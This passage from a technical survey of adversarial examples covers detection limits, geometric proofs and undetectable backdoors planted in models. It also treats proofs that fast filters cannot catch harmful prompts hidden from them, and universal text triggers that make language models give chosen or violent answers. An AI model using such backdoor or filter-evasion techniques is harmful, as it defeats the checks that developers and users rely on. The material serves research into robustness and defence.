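The theorem makes such claims suspect, but it does not make detection impossible or limit the robust accuracy achievable on either task. A detector with 79% robust accuracy at 8/255 would be unsurprising, and the reverse construction gives a slow way to build a similar one. Tramèr acknowledges that any of the twelve could in principle have been a real breakthrough. A detector may also aim only to catch careless attackers, which the theorem does not address.

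The proof also needs a true distance metric, which must satisfy the triangle inequality. If the size of a sticker is measured by the number of adjacent pixels it covers, that inequality fails and the proof does not apply. A jailbreak often has no original text from which to measure a distance.

Limits on classifiers also imply limits on detectors. If no classifier can reach some robust accuracy at distance ε, no detector can reach it at 2ε, because the construction would turn that detector into a classifier that reaches it at ε. (Tramèr's paper gives the detector's distance as ε/2, apparently by mistake.) A proof that every classifier must fail on small perturbations would therefore restrict detectors as well, and several researchers have tried to find one using geometry.

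### Why a small error region can be close to everything

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues studied an artificial task in which a model must tell whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3 with the same centre. Points are spread evenly over each sphere. The researchers asked how far a typical point is from the nearest point the model misclassifies.

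With only two dimensions, the inner "sphere" is a circle. If the errors form a single arc covering 1% of it, a random point is on average about 1.5 times the radius from the nearest error, measured along the circle. In 3,072 dimensions the answer is very different:

1. A point on a sphere of radius 1 has 3,072 coordinates whose squares add up to 1. A typical coordinate is therefore about 1/√3,072, or 1/55.4, which is 0.018.
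2. Pick any direction as "north". A point's coordinate in that direction is its height above the equator, and across the sphere these heights follow almost exactly a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.018.
3. Let the errors fill a cap around the north pole that covers 1% of the surface. The edge of the cap is at the height that only 1% of points exceed, which on a bell curve is 2.33 standard deviations, or 2.33/55.4 ≈ 0.042.
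4. Most points lie close to the equator, so the average distance to the cap is also about 0.042 of the radius.

Two random points on this sphere are about 1.41 apart, so the nearest error is some 34 times closer than another random point. A cap is also the best arrangement the defender could hope for. By a theorem known as an isoperimetric inequality, no other region of the same size is farther from the rest of the sphere on average. If the error rate is μ, the average distance to the nearest error in n dimensions is therefore at most about

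Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

for every possible model, where Φ⁻¹ converts a share of a bell curve into a number of standard deviations. Reducing the error rate helps only slowly. At one error in a million the distance is 4.75/55.4, or 0.086, so a 10,000-fold improvement in accuracy only about doubles it.

Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network on spheres in 500 dimensions. It made no errors on 20 million random test points, yet a gradient search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. The search never left the sphere, so each error it found was a legitimate data point. The researchers concluded that on this data adversarial examples have no identifying mark that a detector could learn. This does not settle whether adversarial photographs share a signature, because the conclusion depends on every point of the sphere being equally likely, and an altered photograph may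 well look statistically unlike any natural one.

The proof links distance to the error rate but does not show that errors are inevitable. Another network, whose design suited the task, learned from 50 million training points to separate the two spheres perfectly, so it had no error region and therefore no adversarial examples.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result that does not depend on the error rate. They assume instead that the pictures in each class are well spread out. Treat a picture as a point in a cube with one dimension per pixel value, and choose a class to which the classifier assigns no more than half of the cube. A random picture from that class is then either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε, with probability at least

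1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

Here U measures how tightly the class is packed at its densest point, and equals 1 if the class fills the whole cube evenly. When U = 1, setting ε = 1 gives a probability of 99.97%. For a picture with 3,072 values, this budget allows each value to change by about 4.6 brightness levels. But a class with U = 1 is pure random noise.

Real classes are packed far more tightly, and the guarantee soon disappears. Suppose a class consists of random noise limited to the darker half of the brightness range. U is then 2 to the power of 3,072, a number with 925 digits. The formula guarantees nothing until ε exceeds about 18, but two random pictures from this class are only about 11 apart. Photographs are more concentrated still, because neighbouring pixels tend to match. The formula is also weak for L∞ budgets. At 8/255 it gives a negative probability even when U = 1, though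 Shafahi and colleagues derive a tighter version for a class that occupies a small part of the cube.

The proofs also define adversarial examples differently. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) distinguishes proofs that count any change in the model's answer from proofs that count only wrong answers. Shafahi and colleagues count any change from the original class, so if altering a picture of a cat turns it into a real picture of a dog, a classifier that correctly answers "dog" still counts as having failed.

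Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), as summarised by Shafahi and colleagues, instead assume that a generator produces every picture from a list of random numbers drawn from bell curves. Such lists behave much like points on a high-dimensional sphere, so a short step from most of them crosses into another class. If the generator turns short steps into small changes in the picture, the picture has a close neighbour with a different label. Gilmer and colleagues note that the result covers even perfect classifiers. Whether it applies to photographs depends on how closely such a generator resembles the process that produces them. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that adversarial examples also exist for one particular kind of model, untrained image networks with random weights.

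Results on real images give good reason to doubt that geometry alone makes image classifiers vulnerable. Gilmer and colleagues searched for a possible error region that would contain 1% of real handwritten digits and lie far from the rest, and found one at an average L2 distance of 6.59. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so the data would allow a model to be about five times more robust. Digits vary mainly along a few directions, so a small region at the far end of one of them can be far from most digits. A sphere has no such region because all its directions are alike.

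Human vision is another reason for doubt. Tramèr notes that researchers usually presume people can recognise slightly altered photographs reliably. If so, no theorem can correctly rule out every robust classifier of photographs for changes too small to see. Shafahi and colleagues themselves conclude that the distribution of the data matters more than the number of dimensions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, also states that the sphere result probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself. Even where the geometric proofs apply, they show only that an error is nearby, not how many queries an attacker would need to find it.

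### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Cryptographers prove another kind of limit by assuming that no program can solve certain mathematical problems in a reasonable time, then showing that a successful defence would have to solve one of them. The assumptions are unproven, but much of the world's encryption relies on similar ones.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) applied this method to a dishonest supplier. A bank pays a contractor to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The contractor plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the model's answer by altering an application very slightly. The change might be only in the last digits of the requested sum. The contractor could then sell approvals. The bank wants to test the model for backdoors before using it.

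One construction works on any model and uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but nobody can forge one without the secret key. The contractor adds a signature check that runs beside the original model and treats one part of each input as a message and another as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the added code changes the answer. Otherwise, the system returns the original model's answer. Without the secret key, no efficient program can find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ, so the bank can't detect the backdoor by sending test applications, however many it tries. Seeing some backdoored applications doesn't help an outsider make new ones either.

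A bank that examined the model's insides might still notice the signature check, because this construction does not hide it. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore built a second kind of backdoor for two simple types of network, each with a single hidden layer of random weights. The contractor runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Under the cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, even with access to all the weights and training data. To trigger the backdoor, the contractor adds a fixed secret pattern to the input. This backdoor is easier to steal than the first, since anyone who sees one application before and after the change can work out the pattern.

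These backdoors also limit what anyone can certify about robustness. Suppose an honest training method produces models with no adversarial examples, and a contractor can plant an undetectable backdoor in them. Every input to the backdoored model then has an adversarial example, yet no efficient test can distinguish that model from a robust one. An inspector who receives only the finished model therefore can't certify that it is robust.

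The theorem concerns a trainer who deliberately planted a weakness and holds the key to it. Ordinary adversarial examples arise without any such plan, and anyone can search for them, so the theorem does not prove that they are undetectable. The stronger guarantee, that even a tester who can read the weights cannot detect the backdoor, covers only the two simple types of network. Developers usually train all of a network's layers at length, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether that kind of backdoor would survive further training, though they proved that the signature backdoor can be made to survive it.

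A defence can sometimes disarm a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed one that averages the model's output over many copies of the input, each with random noise added. If the noise is much larger than the change that triggers the backdoor, the original and the altered application get nearly the same output. The defence works only if the size of the trigger is limited. A contractor who knows how much noise to expect can design a larger trigger, and too much noise makes the model useless for honest applicants.

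### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Developers of chatbots often place a filter in front of the model to block harmful prompts. The filter normally uses less computing power than the model. If it were equally powerful, the developer could use it in place of the model, and would also have to make sure that the filter itself was safe. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this difference in power can cause the filter to fail.

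Their main theorem is that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model and a way of writing harmful prompts for it such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to set but take a long calculation to solve, however many computers share the work. The filter, unlike the model, doesn't have time to finish the calculation. If the model and the attacker also share a secret key, the filter fails even when it can run for longer than the model.

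Filters on the model's answers have more information, since they receive both the prompt and the reply. Ball and colleagues proved that these can fail as well, again even if they run for longer than the model. But they were free to choose what counts as harm in the proof, and they chose a kind that is very hard to recognise. They point out that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their example of the difficult kind is a long business plan that subtly recommends excluding clients with certain characteristics.

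These theorems show that no filter outside a model can protect every possible model. Ball and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that no such filter can make a model safe. They admit that the model in the main proof may behave in a contrived way, since it is designed to find and obey instructions hidden in innocent-looking text. In response, they cite a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain that experts had thought too artificial to matter until a thief used it in 2016 to steal over $60 million. The example shows that seemingly artificial weaknesses sometimes matter in practice, but it doesn't show that the weakness in the proof will.

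The developer of a deployed chatbot needs to know how often its model will follow instructions that its filter can't read, and how much effort the attack takes. The theorem that some model defeats every fast filter doesn't provide these numbers, so the developer has to measure them by testing the actual system. A low attack success rate in those tests would not contradict the theorem.

### When extra computing helps the attacker or the defender

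Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026) study how large the gap in computing power must be in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*. They set no perturbation budget, so the attacker may send any inputs, in batches. The defender answers each input and may flag it as suspicious. They define a transferable attack strictly, as one procedure that makes every defender below a certain size answer many inputs wrongly while flagging them about as often as natural ones. A defence is a published model with a flagging rule such that, against every attacker below a certain size, either the model answers mostly correctly or its flag rate visibly changes.

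Such an attack exists for a simple task constructed only to demonstrate it. Each input contains a public encryption key, a plain 0 or 1, and an encrypted 0 or 1. The correct answer is the encrypted digit. In natural inputs the two digits match, so a model can learn to copy the plain one. The attacker chooses the plain digit at random, so it no longer indicates the answer. Any defender who can't break the encryption is then wrong about half the time and can't tell these inputs from natural ones. Adversarial inputs for this task therefore provably have no signature that an efficient detector could find.

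Gluch and colleagues prove that, for classification in general, a side with a quadratic advantage in computation can use one procedure to attack every weaker defender, build one defence against every weaker attacker, or do both. Leaving out constants, a quadratic advantage means, for example, that the stronger side can run a trillion operations and the weaker side fewer than a million. The theorem applies to any task that a model can learn with a budget somewhat below the weaker side's.

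The proof treats the contest as a game in which the defender scores points for correct answers and for telling attacks apart from natural inputs. Each side has a nearly optimal strategy that picks at random from a few programs. If the attacker's strategy keeps every defender's score low, it is a transferable attack. If the defender's strategy scores well against every attacker, the defender publishes an ordinary trained model and uses the strategy to check it. The defender privately tosses a coin to choose between flagging the inputs that the strategy would flag and flagging those on which the strategy's answer differs from the model's.

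The theorem's guarantee is weaker than the word "defence" suggests. In one of the paper's worked examples, the defence guarantees only that an attacker either causes errors on at most 54% of inputs or shifts the flag rate by at least 0.1 percentage points. A defender would need many inputs to notice so small a shift, and noticing it would not reveal which inputs were attacks. Tramèr's equivalence doesn't apply here either, because it requires a detector that handles each input correctly on its own and a fixed limit on the attacker's changes.

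When a question can have many valid answers, as most requests to a chatbot do, the choice between attack and defence may not hold. Gluch and colleagues construct a task around a long calculation that nobody can speed up by doing several steps at once. Each question gives a state of the calculation, and a valid answer is a later state. If the question gives the state at step 1,000,000, for instance, the answer must be a state at least 1,000 steps later.

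Suppose the defender can train a model for at most about a million steps and then publishes it as a fixed model. The attacker asks it a question and feeds each answer back as the next question for about 2,000 rounds, until the model reaches the end of what it learned and fails. The attacker then encrypts the question on which it failed, so that the defender can't see how far along the calculation is, and sends it. Under the cryptographic assumptions, every fixed model trained within this limit has such a breaking point if running it takes little enough computation.

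A defender who may compute after receiving the question does much better. This defender takes the state in the question and continues the calculation for another 1,000 steps, using a form of encryption that allows calculation on hidden data. The attacker can't send a question from far beyond step 1,000,000 without first doing all the steps leading to it. About 1,000 steps of work after the question arrives are therefore enough, although a million steps of advance training were not. The task therefore has no transferable attack, meaning one that fools every defender, and no fixed defence.

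This separation can't occur in classification, where each input has only one correct answer. The defender can build the extra calculation into the flagging rule and flag any input on which its result differs from the published model's. In tasks with many valid answers, both results may be valid, so a difference doesn't show that the model is wrong. Gluch and colleagues leave open whether such tasks always have an attack or a defence once the advantage is quadratic or larger, and whether some classification task has neither when the advantage is smaller.

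They present the result as formal evidence that computation done when a question arrives can improve robustness, as experiments on reasoning models have also suggested. The proof covers one specially built task. Its defender ignores the trained model when a question arrives and does a separate calculation whose result anyone can check, so it does not closely resemble a chatbot that thinks for longer before replying. Nobody has yet shown that any task requires a robust defender to use its trained model at that stage.

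## Experiments on where adversarial examples come from and how much they share

Geometric theorems have not settled whether altered photographs share a recognisable feature, so researchers have studied trained networks to find what causes adversarial examples. If the cause is accidental defects in one network's weights, another network trained on the same pictures should have different defects. If adversarial examples exploit something in the pictures, every network trained on them should have much the same weakness, and a defender might hope that attacks on that weakness have something in common.

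### Learning from pictures that look mislabelled

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether perturbations contain anything that a model can learn from:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the CIFAR-10 photographs.
2. For each training picture, choose a wrong class and add a small perturbation that makes the classifier give that class.
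3. Relabel the picture as the wrong class. To a person, the label now looks like a plain mistake.
4. Train a new classifier from scratch on these pictures alone.
5. Test it on ordinary, unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

They ran the experiment twice, once choosing each wrong class at random and once using a fixed rule, and repeated both versions on a reduced form of ImageNet. The new classifiers' accuracy on ordinary photographs was:

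| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, wrong class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. The last row is the most surprising. If the rule labels every bird "cat" and every cat "deer", a model that learned what a person sees in these pictures would call an ordinary cat a deer. The new model instead classified 43.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, although only the perturbation added to the birds linked the label "cat" to real cats in its training.

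Ilyas and colleagues concluded that perturbations carry real predictive patterns, which they call non-robust features. A feature here is any number computed from a picture. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst change d that the budget allows:

average of [min over d of y · f(x + d)] > 0.

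Suppose a model tells cats from dogs using two features. Ear shape averages 1 on cats and −1 on dogs, and a faint texture averages 0.2 on cats and −0.2 on dogs. An attacker who can shift either feature by 0.5 can lower an average cat's ear shape value only to 0.5, which still indicates a cat, but can lower its texture value to −0.3, which indicates a dog. Ordinary training rewards a model for using both features because both help predict the label.

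The researchers also tried to remove the fragile features from the data. They took an adversarially trained network and, for each training picture, adjusted an unrelated picture until the network's last hidden layer responded to both in the same way. The adjusted picture should contain mainly the features that the robust network uses. An ordinary network trained on these pictures became more robust without being trained on any attacks. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated this experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and measured a robust accuracy of 42.2% at an L∞ budget of 3/255, against 3.7% for a network trained on the original photographs. At 8/255 the benefit almost vanished. The new network's robust accuracy was 2.0%, against 61.6% for the adversarially trained one. Crawford and colleagues also reproduced the relabelling experiment, with an accuracy of 62.0%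 when the new classes were random and 33.4% when they followed the fixed rule.

### Replies to the relabelling experiment

The online journal *Distill* published several replies in 2019, along with the original researchers' answers. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed out that an attack aimed at "cat" may add a trace of what a person would also recognise as a cat. When the labels are otherwise random, even a trace is informative. Goh trained a linear model using only provably robust features. After training on the random-class set, it scored 23.5% on ordinary photographs, so part of the 63.3% probably comes from robust features. After training on the fixed-rule set, it scored 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. The lower figure of 43.7%, from the fixed-rule set, is therefore better evidence for non-robust features.

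Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a model can learn from wrong labels without any perturbations. He trained a network for only two passes through CIFAR-10, so it still made many mistakes. He kept the 18,768 training pictures it got wrong and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained on those alone reached 49.7% accuracy on ordinary photographs. In another experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing as digits, so a dress might be labelled "8". A second network, trained only on the clothing with these labels, classified 91% of real digits correctly. Wallace argued that wrong labels leak information about the network that produced them, and that the relabelling experiment is a special case of this.

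Ilyas and colleagues replied that the leaked information consists of useful patterns. A half-trained network may label a horse on grass a "frog" because it associates green backgrounds with frogs, and a second network can learn that association from the wrong label. Their result also held when the two networks had different architectures, so the second could not have copied the first one's weights.

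The reply that did most to change the picture was Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. Nakkiran searched for perturbations that fool one network, f, while ten separately trained networks still give the correct answer. Each step of the search reduces

L(f, x′, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x′, y),

where L is the loss, x′ the altered picture, t the wrong target, y the correct label and fᵢ one of the ten other networks. With an L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and the fixed relabelling rule for the last row, the results were:

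| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the network attacked | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Success on a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy of a model trained on the relabelled pictures | 23.7% | 2.5% |

Nakkiran's perturbations almost always fooled the network they were designed for but hardly ever fooled a new one, and a new model trained on them learned nothing useful about ordinary photographs. Such perturbations are defects of one network. They also weaken Wallace's explanation, because these labels came from a trained network too, yet the second model did not recover what the first had learned.

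Such defects can arise even when the data contain no fragile patterns. Nakkiran trained a network to tell black pictures from white ones, with slight noise in the pixels and wrong labels on 10% of the pictures. A simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. A deep network was robust after one pass through the data, but after it had trained long enough to memorise the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 altered its answer on almost every test picture.

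Ilyas and colleagues accepted these results and had already conceded in their paper that adversarial examples may have other causes. They still argued that removing the defects will not make a network safe as long as some attacks exploit useful patterns.

### How common each kind is

Crawford and colleagues estimated how often attacks exploit patterns in the data and how often they exploit defects. They trained four more networks in the same way as the one under attack, from different random starting weights, and compared the group's average response to each picture before and after the attack. A score of 0 means that the group saw no change, so the perturbation exploited a defect in the attacked network alone. A score of 1 means that the two pictures looked as different to the group as natural pictures from the two classes would. The shares of successful attacks that scored below 0.1 on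 CIFAR-10 were:

| L∞ budget | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | not reported |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not reported | 3.5% |

Small perturbations mostly exploit defects, and larger ones mostly exploit patterns in the data. The cut-off of 0.1 is arbitrary, and Crawford and colleagues think the two kinds of attack lie on a continuum. At 8/255, the usual limit on perturbation size for CIFAR-10, defects account for almost none of the successful attacks on the ordinary network and over a third of those on the adversarially trained one. The balance between the two kinds therefore depends on the defence as well as the perturbation size.

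The two kinds also behave differently under image processing. Crawford and colleagues made perturbations of both kinds with a budget of 16/255, then randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the altered images. The network returned to the correct label on 85.7% of the images made by Nakkiran's method, but kept the attacker's label on 95.1% of those made by ordinary PGD. A detector that flagged images whose label changed under such processing would catch most attacks made by Nakkiran's method but miss nearly all of those made by ordinary PGD.

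Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours weights that still perform well when changed slightly, also works against only one of the two weaknesses. At 1/255, it cut the share of attacks scoring below 0.1 from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%. It did not make patterns in the data harder to manipulate. The average L∞ change needed to manipulate them stayed at 0.013, whereas adversarial training raised it to 0.051.

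*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questioned whether non-robust features are useful at all. Networks trained on the filtered pictures had poor robustness, and according to Crawford and colleagues, the paper took this as a sign that robust features alone do not make a network robust. Crawford and colleagues suggest instead that these networks seem to have relearned fragile features from pictures that were supposed to exclude them. Most successful attacks on the networks at 8/255 again manipulated patterns in the data, and only 9.6% scored below 0.1.

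### How much of picture space a network calls a cat

A network must give some answer for every possible picture, including the vast majority that look like static. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all pictures to which a network assigns a given class with more than 90% confidence, which they call the network's perceptual manifold for that class. To sample it, they started from random noise and followed the gradient towards a higher probability of "cat", keeping each pixel between black and white, until the confidence passed 90%. They then measured how many directions the samples spread into, using the participation ratio

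(λ₁ + λ₂ + … )² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … ),

where each λ is the variance of the samples along one principal direction. Equal variance in three directions gives 3, while variances of 8, 1 and 1 give only 100/66, or about 1.5.

The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and about 10 for real photographs of one class. An alternative estimate, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. The paper's summary compares 3,060 with 20, which come from different methods, but the gap is large under either method.

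Larger models gave similar results. CLIP, a model that matches pictures to written descriptions, had a ratio above 135,000 out of 150,528 for descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom". The ratio was no different for a string of random letters. The samples looked like static, even though they had to score 0.6 on CLIP's similarity scale, where a real photograph of a cat scores only about 0.3 against a simple description.

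Salvatore and colleagues propose that this is why adversarial examples exist. If the pictures that a network confidently calls "cat" extend through nearly all of picture space, any photograph of a dog must lie close to one of them. They derived a formula for a simplified case in which the "cat" region is an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D. As long as d is small, the expected squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid is about

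(D − d)/6,

because two random brightness values between 0 and 1 differ by a squared distance of 1/6 on average, and the ellipsoid can't adjust to the picture in the directions it lacks. With D = 3,072 and d = 20 this gives 509. At full dimension the squared distance falls to about 50 in their simulation. An attack that changes every value by 8/255 covers a squared distance of only 3,072 × (8/255)² ≈ 3, so the toy model explains why the distance shrinks but does not bring it down to the size of a real attack.

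The hypothesis also predicts that more robust networks have lower-dimensional regions. Salvatore and colleagues tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracy ranged from zero to over 70%, and found that the dimension fell as robust accuracy rose. Random noise also lay farther from the lower-dimensional regions. The most robust networks still had a participation ratio of about 250, about 25 times that of photographs. In one of them, samples from the classes with the lowest ratios, between 80 and 140, began to look like a horse, a dog and a deer.

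This correlation does not show that high dimension causes the weakness. Training the robust networks to resist attacks may have lowered the dimension as a side effect, and nobody has yet lowered it by other means and checked whether robustness follows. The measurement also depends on where the sampling starts. Random noise already varies in every direction, so if the search moves it only slightly, the samples keep nearly all of that spread. A ratio near 3,072 then shows that an image the network confidently labels "cat" lies close to almost any noise picture, but it does not measure the volume of the "cat" region.

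### Features that share neurons

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause of adversarial examples in how a network stores what it has learned. A network that needs to represent many more features than it has neurons can give each feature its own pattern of activity across shared neurons, an arrangement called superposition. The patterns overlap, so each active feature slightly activates others. This does little harm when only a few features are active at once, because the network can learn a threshold that suppresses weak signals.

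An attacker can overcome the threshold by activating many features slightly. Suppose that the "gibbon" feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 30 others and that the network ignores any signal below 0.2. An ordinary picture activates two of the 30 at strength 0.5, which sends 2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1 to "gibbon", below the threshold. The attacker activates all 30 at strength 0.1, which sends 30 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.3, above the threshold, even though the L2 norm of the activations is smaller (0.55 against 0.71). On this account, a perturbation looks like noise because the activated features have nothing in common except their overlap with the target.

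Gorton and Lewis tested this on small models that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They trained 30 such models on data of varying sparsity, because a model packs in more features (greater superposition) when fewer of them are active at once. The models became more vulnerable as superposition increased, apart from a dip where pairs of features shared one direction with opposite signs. Training the same kinds of model on attacks reduced superposition, and a robust model had about half as much overlap as the non-robust model they compared it with. In small models, changing either superposition or robustness therefore changes the other.

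The evidence from a real image network covers only how robustness affects superposition, not the reverse. Gorton and Lewis fitted sparse autoencoders, tools meant to separate a network's activity into features, to versions of ResNet18 trained to resist attacks of different strengths. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of the more robust networks more accurately, as expected if those networks contained less superposition. But reconstruction accuracy measures superposition only indirectly, and no known method directly changes superposition in a real network. Gorton and Lewis therefore claim only that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples, though they think it may be the main one. This explanation fits the relabelling experiment if perturbations activate real features through their overlaps and the new model learns those features.

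### Perturbations that work on other networks and other inputs

Two attacks may differ in almost every pixel and still exploit the same weakness, so a better test of shared structure is whether a perturbation works in a setting it was not designed for. In Nakkiran's experiment, 52.1% of ordinary L∞ attacks made a newly trained network of the same design give the attacker's chosen label, as did 82.5% of attacks with an L2 budget of 2.5. Such agreement would rarely occur by chance. Targeted attacks transfer less well between networks of different designs. *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) cites rates of 40%, 24% and 11% on three image networks for an attack that Liu and colleagues designed to transfer.

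Ilyas and colleagues linked the transfer of attacks between models to features in the data. They trained five network designs on pictures perturbed against a standard ResNet-50 and relabelled by the fixed rule. Attacks on ResNet-50 transferred most often to the designs that learned most from these pictures.

A single perturbation can also work on many different pictures. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) found patterns that change a network's label for most photographs they are added to. On 50,000 ImageNet pictures, one pattern changed the label more than 90% of the time for some networks and nearly 80% for others, including GoogLeNet, the network in the panda example. Patterns made for different networks looked similar but were not identical. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) needed only 16 pictures to make a pattern that changed 56% of labels.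 Its patterns also worked on other networks, sometimes better than the patterns made for those networks. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports that patterns made for ResNet-18 changed 33 to 49% of labels on other networks, compared with 8 to 10% for a random pattern.

Text models have the same weakness. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for short strings that produce a chosen answer when added to any input. In a task where models judge whether one sentence follows from another, a trigger cut a model's accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on pairs where the sentence does follow. Another trigger made a question-answering model give the same violent phrase in reply to 72% of "why" questions. The researchers found the triggers using one model's weights, but the triggers also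 worked on other models in every task they tried.

These early triggers were usually nonsense. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) gives the example "zoning tapping fiennes" and notes that simple rules can easily detect such strings. But the nonsense was only a by-product of the search. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) produced successful triggers that read naturally to people, and the 2026 paper pursues the same goal. A gibberish filter would therefore stop the 2019 triggers without detecting what made them work.

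### Counting the shared directions

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, asked how many independent ways there are to fool a network on one picture. They looked for perturbations at right angles to one another, so that none is a mixture of the others. Near a given picture, the most effective perturbation of a given L2 size follows the gradient. Suppose that an attack needs only a fraction α of that maximum effect. The greatest possible number of such perturbations is then

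k = 1/α², rounded down,

unless the picture has fewer values than that. The reason is Pythagoras's theorem. Each perturbation has to capture a share α of the gradient's length, and the squares of shares at right angles can't add up to more than 1. If 15% of the maximum effect is enough, there can be 44 of them.

The researchers built such sets for handwritten digits with an L2 budget of 5 and tested how many members also fooled a second network:

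| Networks | Directions that fooled the first | Directions that also fooled the second |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 |

These are averages over test pictures, and the most vulnerable pictures had more than 200 directions. Random mixtures of the directions also worked, fooling the first fully connected network 99% of the time and the second 89%. The often-quoted figure of 25 shared dimensions comes from these two networks. The convolutional networks, which are better suited to images, shared only about two.

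The number of directions depends heavily on the budget. An L2 distance of 5 is an average change of about 0.18 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, which a person can easily see. By the formula, halving the budget doubles α and cuts the number of directions to a quarter, from 44 to about 11.

Tramèr and colleagues also investigated why attacks transfer. On the digits, an attack had to move an input an average distance of 1.64 to reach the first network's decision boundary, and the second network's boundary was only 0.32 away from the first. When the second network had undergone adversarial training, the gap grew to 0.63. A perturbation of length 5 easily crosses both boundaries. However, the researchers built a variant of the digit task on which attacks did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model, though both were vulnerable to direct attack. Transfer is therefore common but not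 inevitable, and a defence could in principle stop attacks borrowed from other models while leaving the model vulnerable to direct attack.

### Speech recognisers share much less

The best evidence that each attack is specific to its target comes from experiments on speech recognition. *The Faults in our ASRs* (2020), a survey that included its own transfer tests, concluded that a perturbation optimised for one speech recogniser is unlikely to work on another, even when both have the same architecture, settings, random seed and training data. The survey attributed this to small random differences introduced by the graphics processors used for training, which lead the two recognisers to learn different decision boundaries. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) cited the same failure between copies of DeepSpeech2 that differed only in their random seed.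 It also mentioned earlier work that linked poor transfer to recurrent designs, which process sound in sequence, and to vocabulary size.

Random differences in training can't be the whole explanation, because Nakkiran's image networks also started from different random weights and half the attacks still transferred. A speech attack has a much harder goal than an image attack, because it has to produce an entire sentence rather than one of ten labels, and a slight difference between recognisers can make a word come out wrong.

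The survey found one partial exception in CommanderSong, an attack that hides commands in songs. It transferred from the open-source recogniser Kaldi to the commercial service iFlytek, but not to DeepSpeech. iFlytek may have been using an adapted version of Kaldi. The survey also notes that another kind of attack, which exploits how recognisers process sound before it reaches the neural network, does transfer.

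*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) disputes the general conclusion. It suggests that the earlier perturbations fitted their target too closely, and reports that five of ten commands transferred to other recognisers at a moderate noise level once the perturbations were made more robust. Ten commands are too few to establish a transfer rate, but the result shows that a failure to transfer may reflect how the attacker searched for perturbations.

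### Why shared structure has not produced one signature

The claim that every attack is distinct is thus too strong for images and text, but closer to the truth for targeted attacks on speech. Defenders have not turned the structure that attacks share into a detector, and the linear model described earlier shows one difficulty. Every successful perturbation of a cat picture lowers the cat score by moving the picture along the direction of the model's weights, so all of them share that direction. But ordinary pictures also differ along it, because the model uses it to tell cats from everything else. A detector that rejected every picture with a low cat score would also reject ordinary pictures of dogs.

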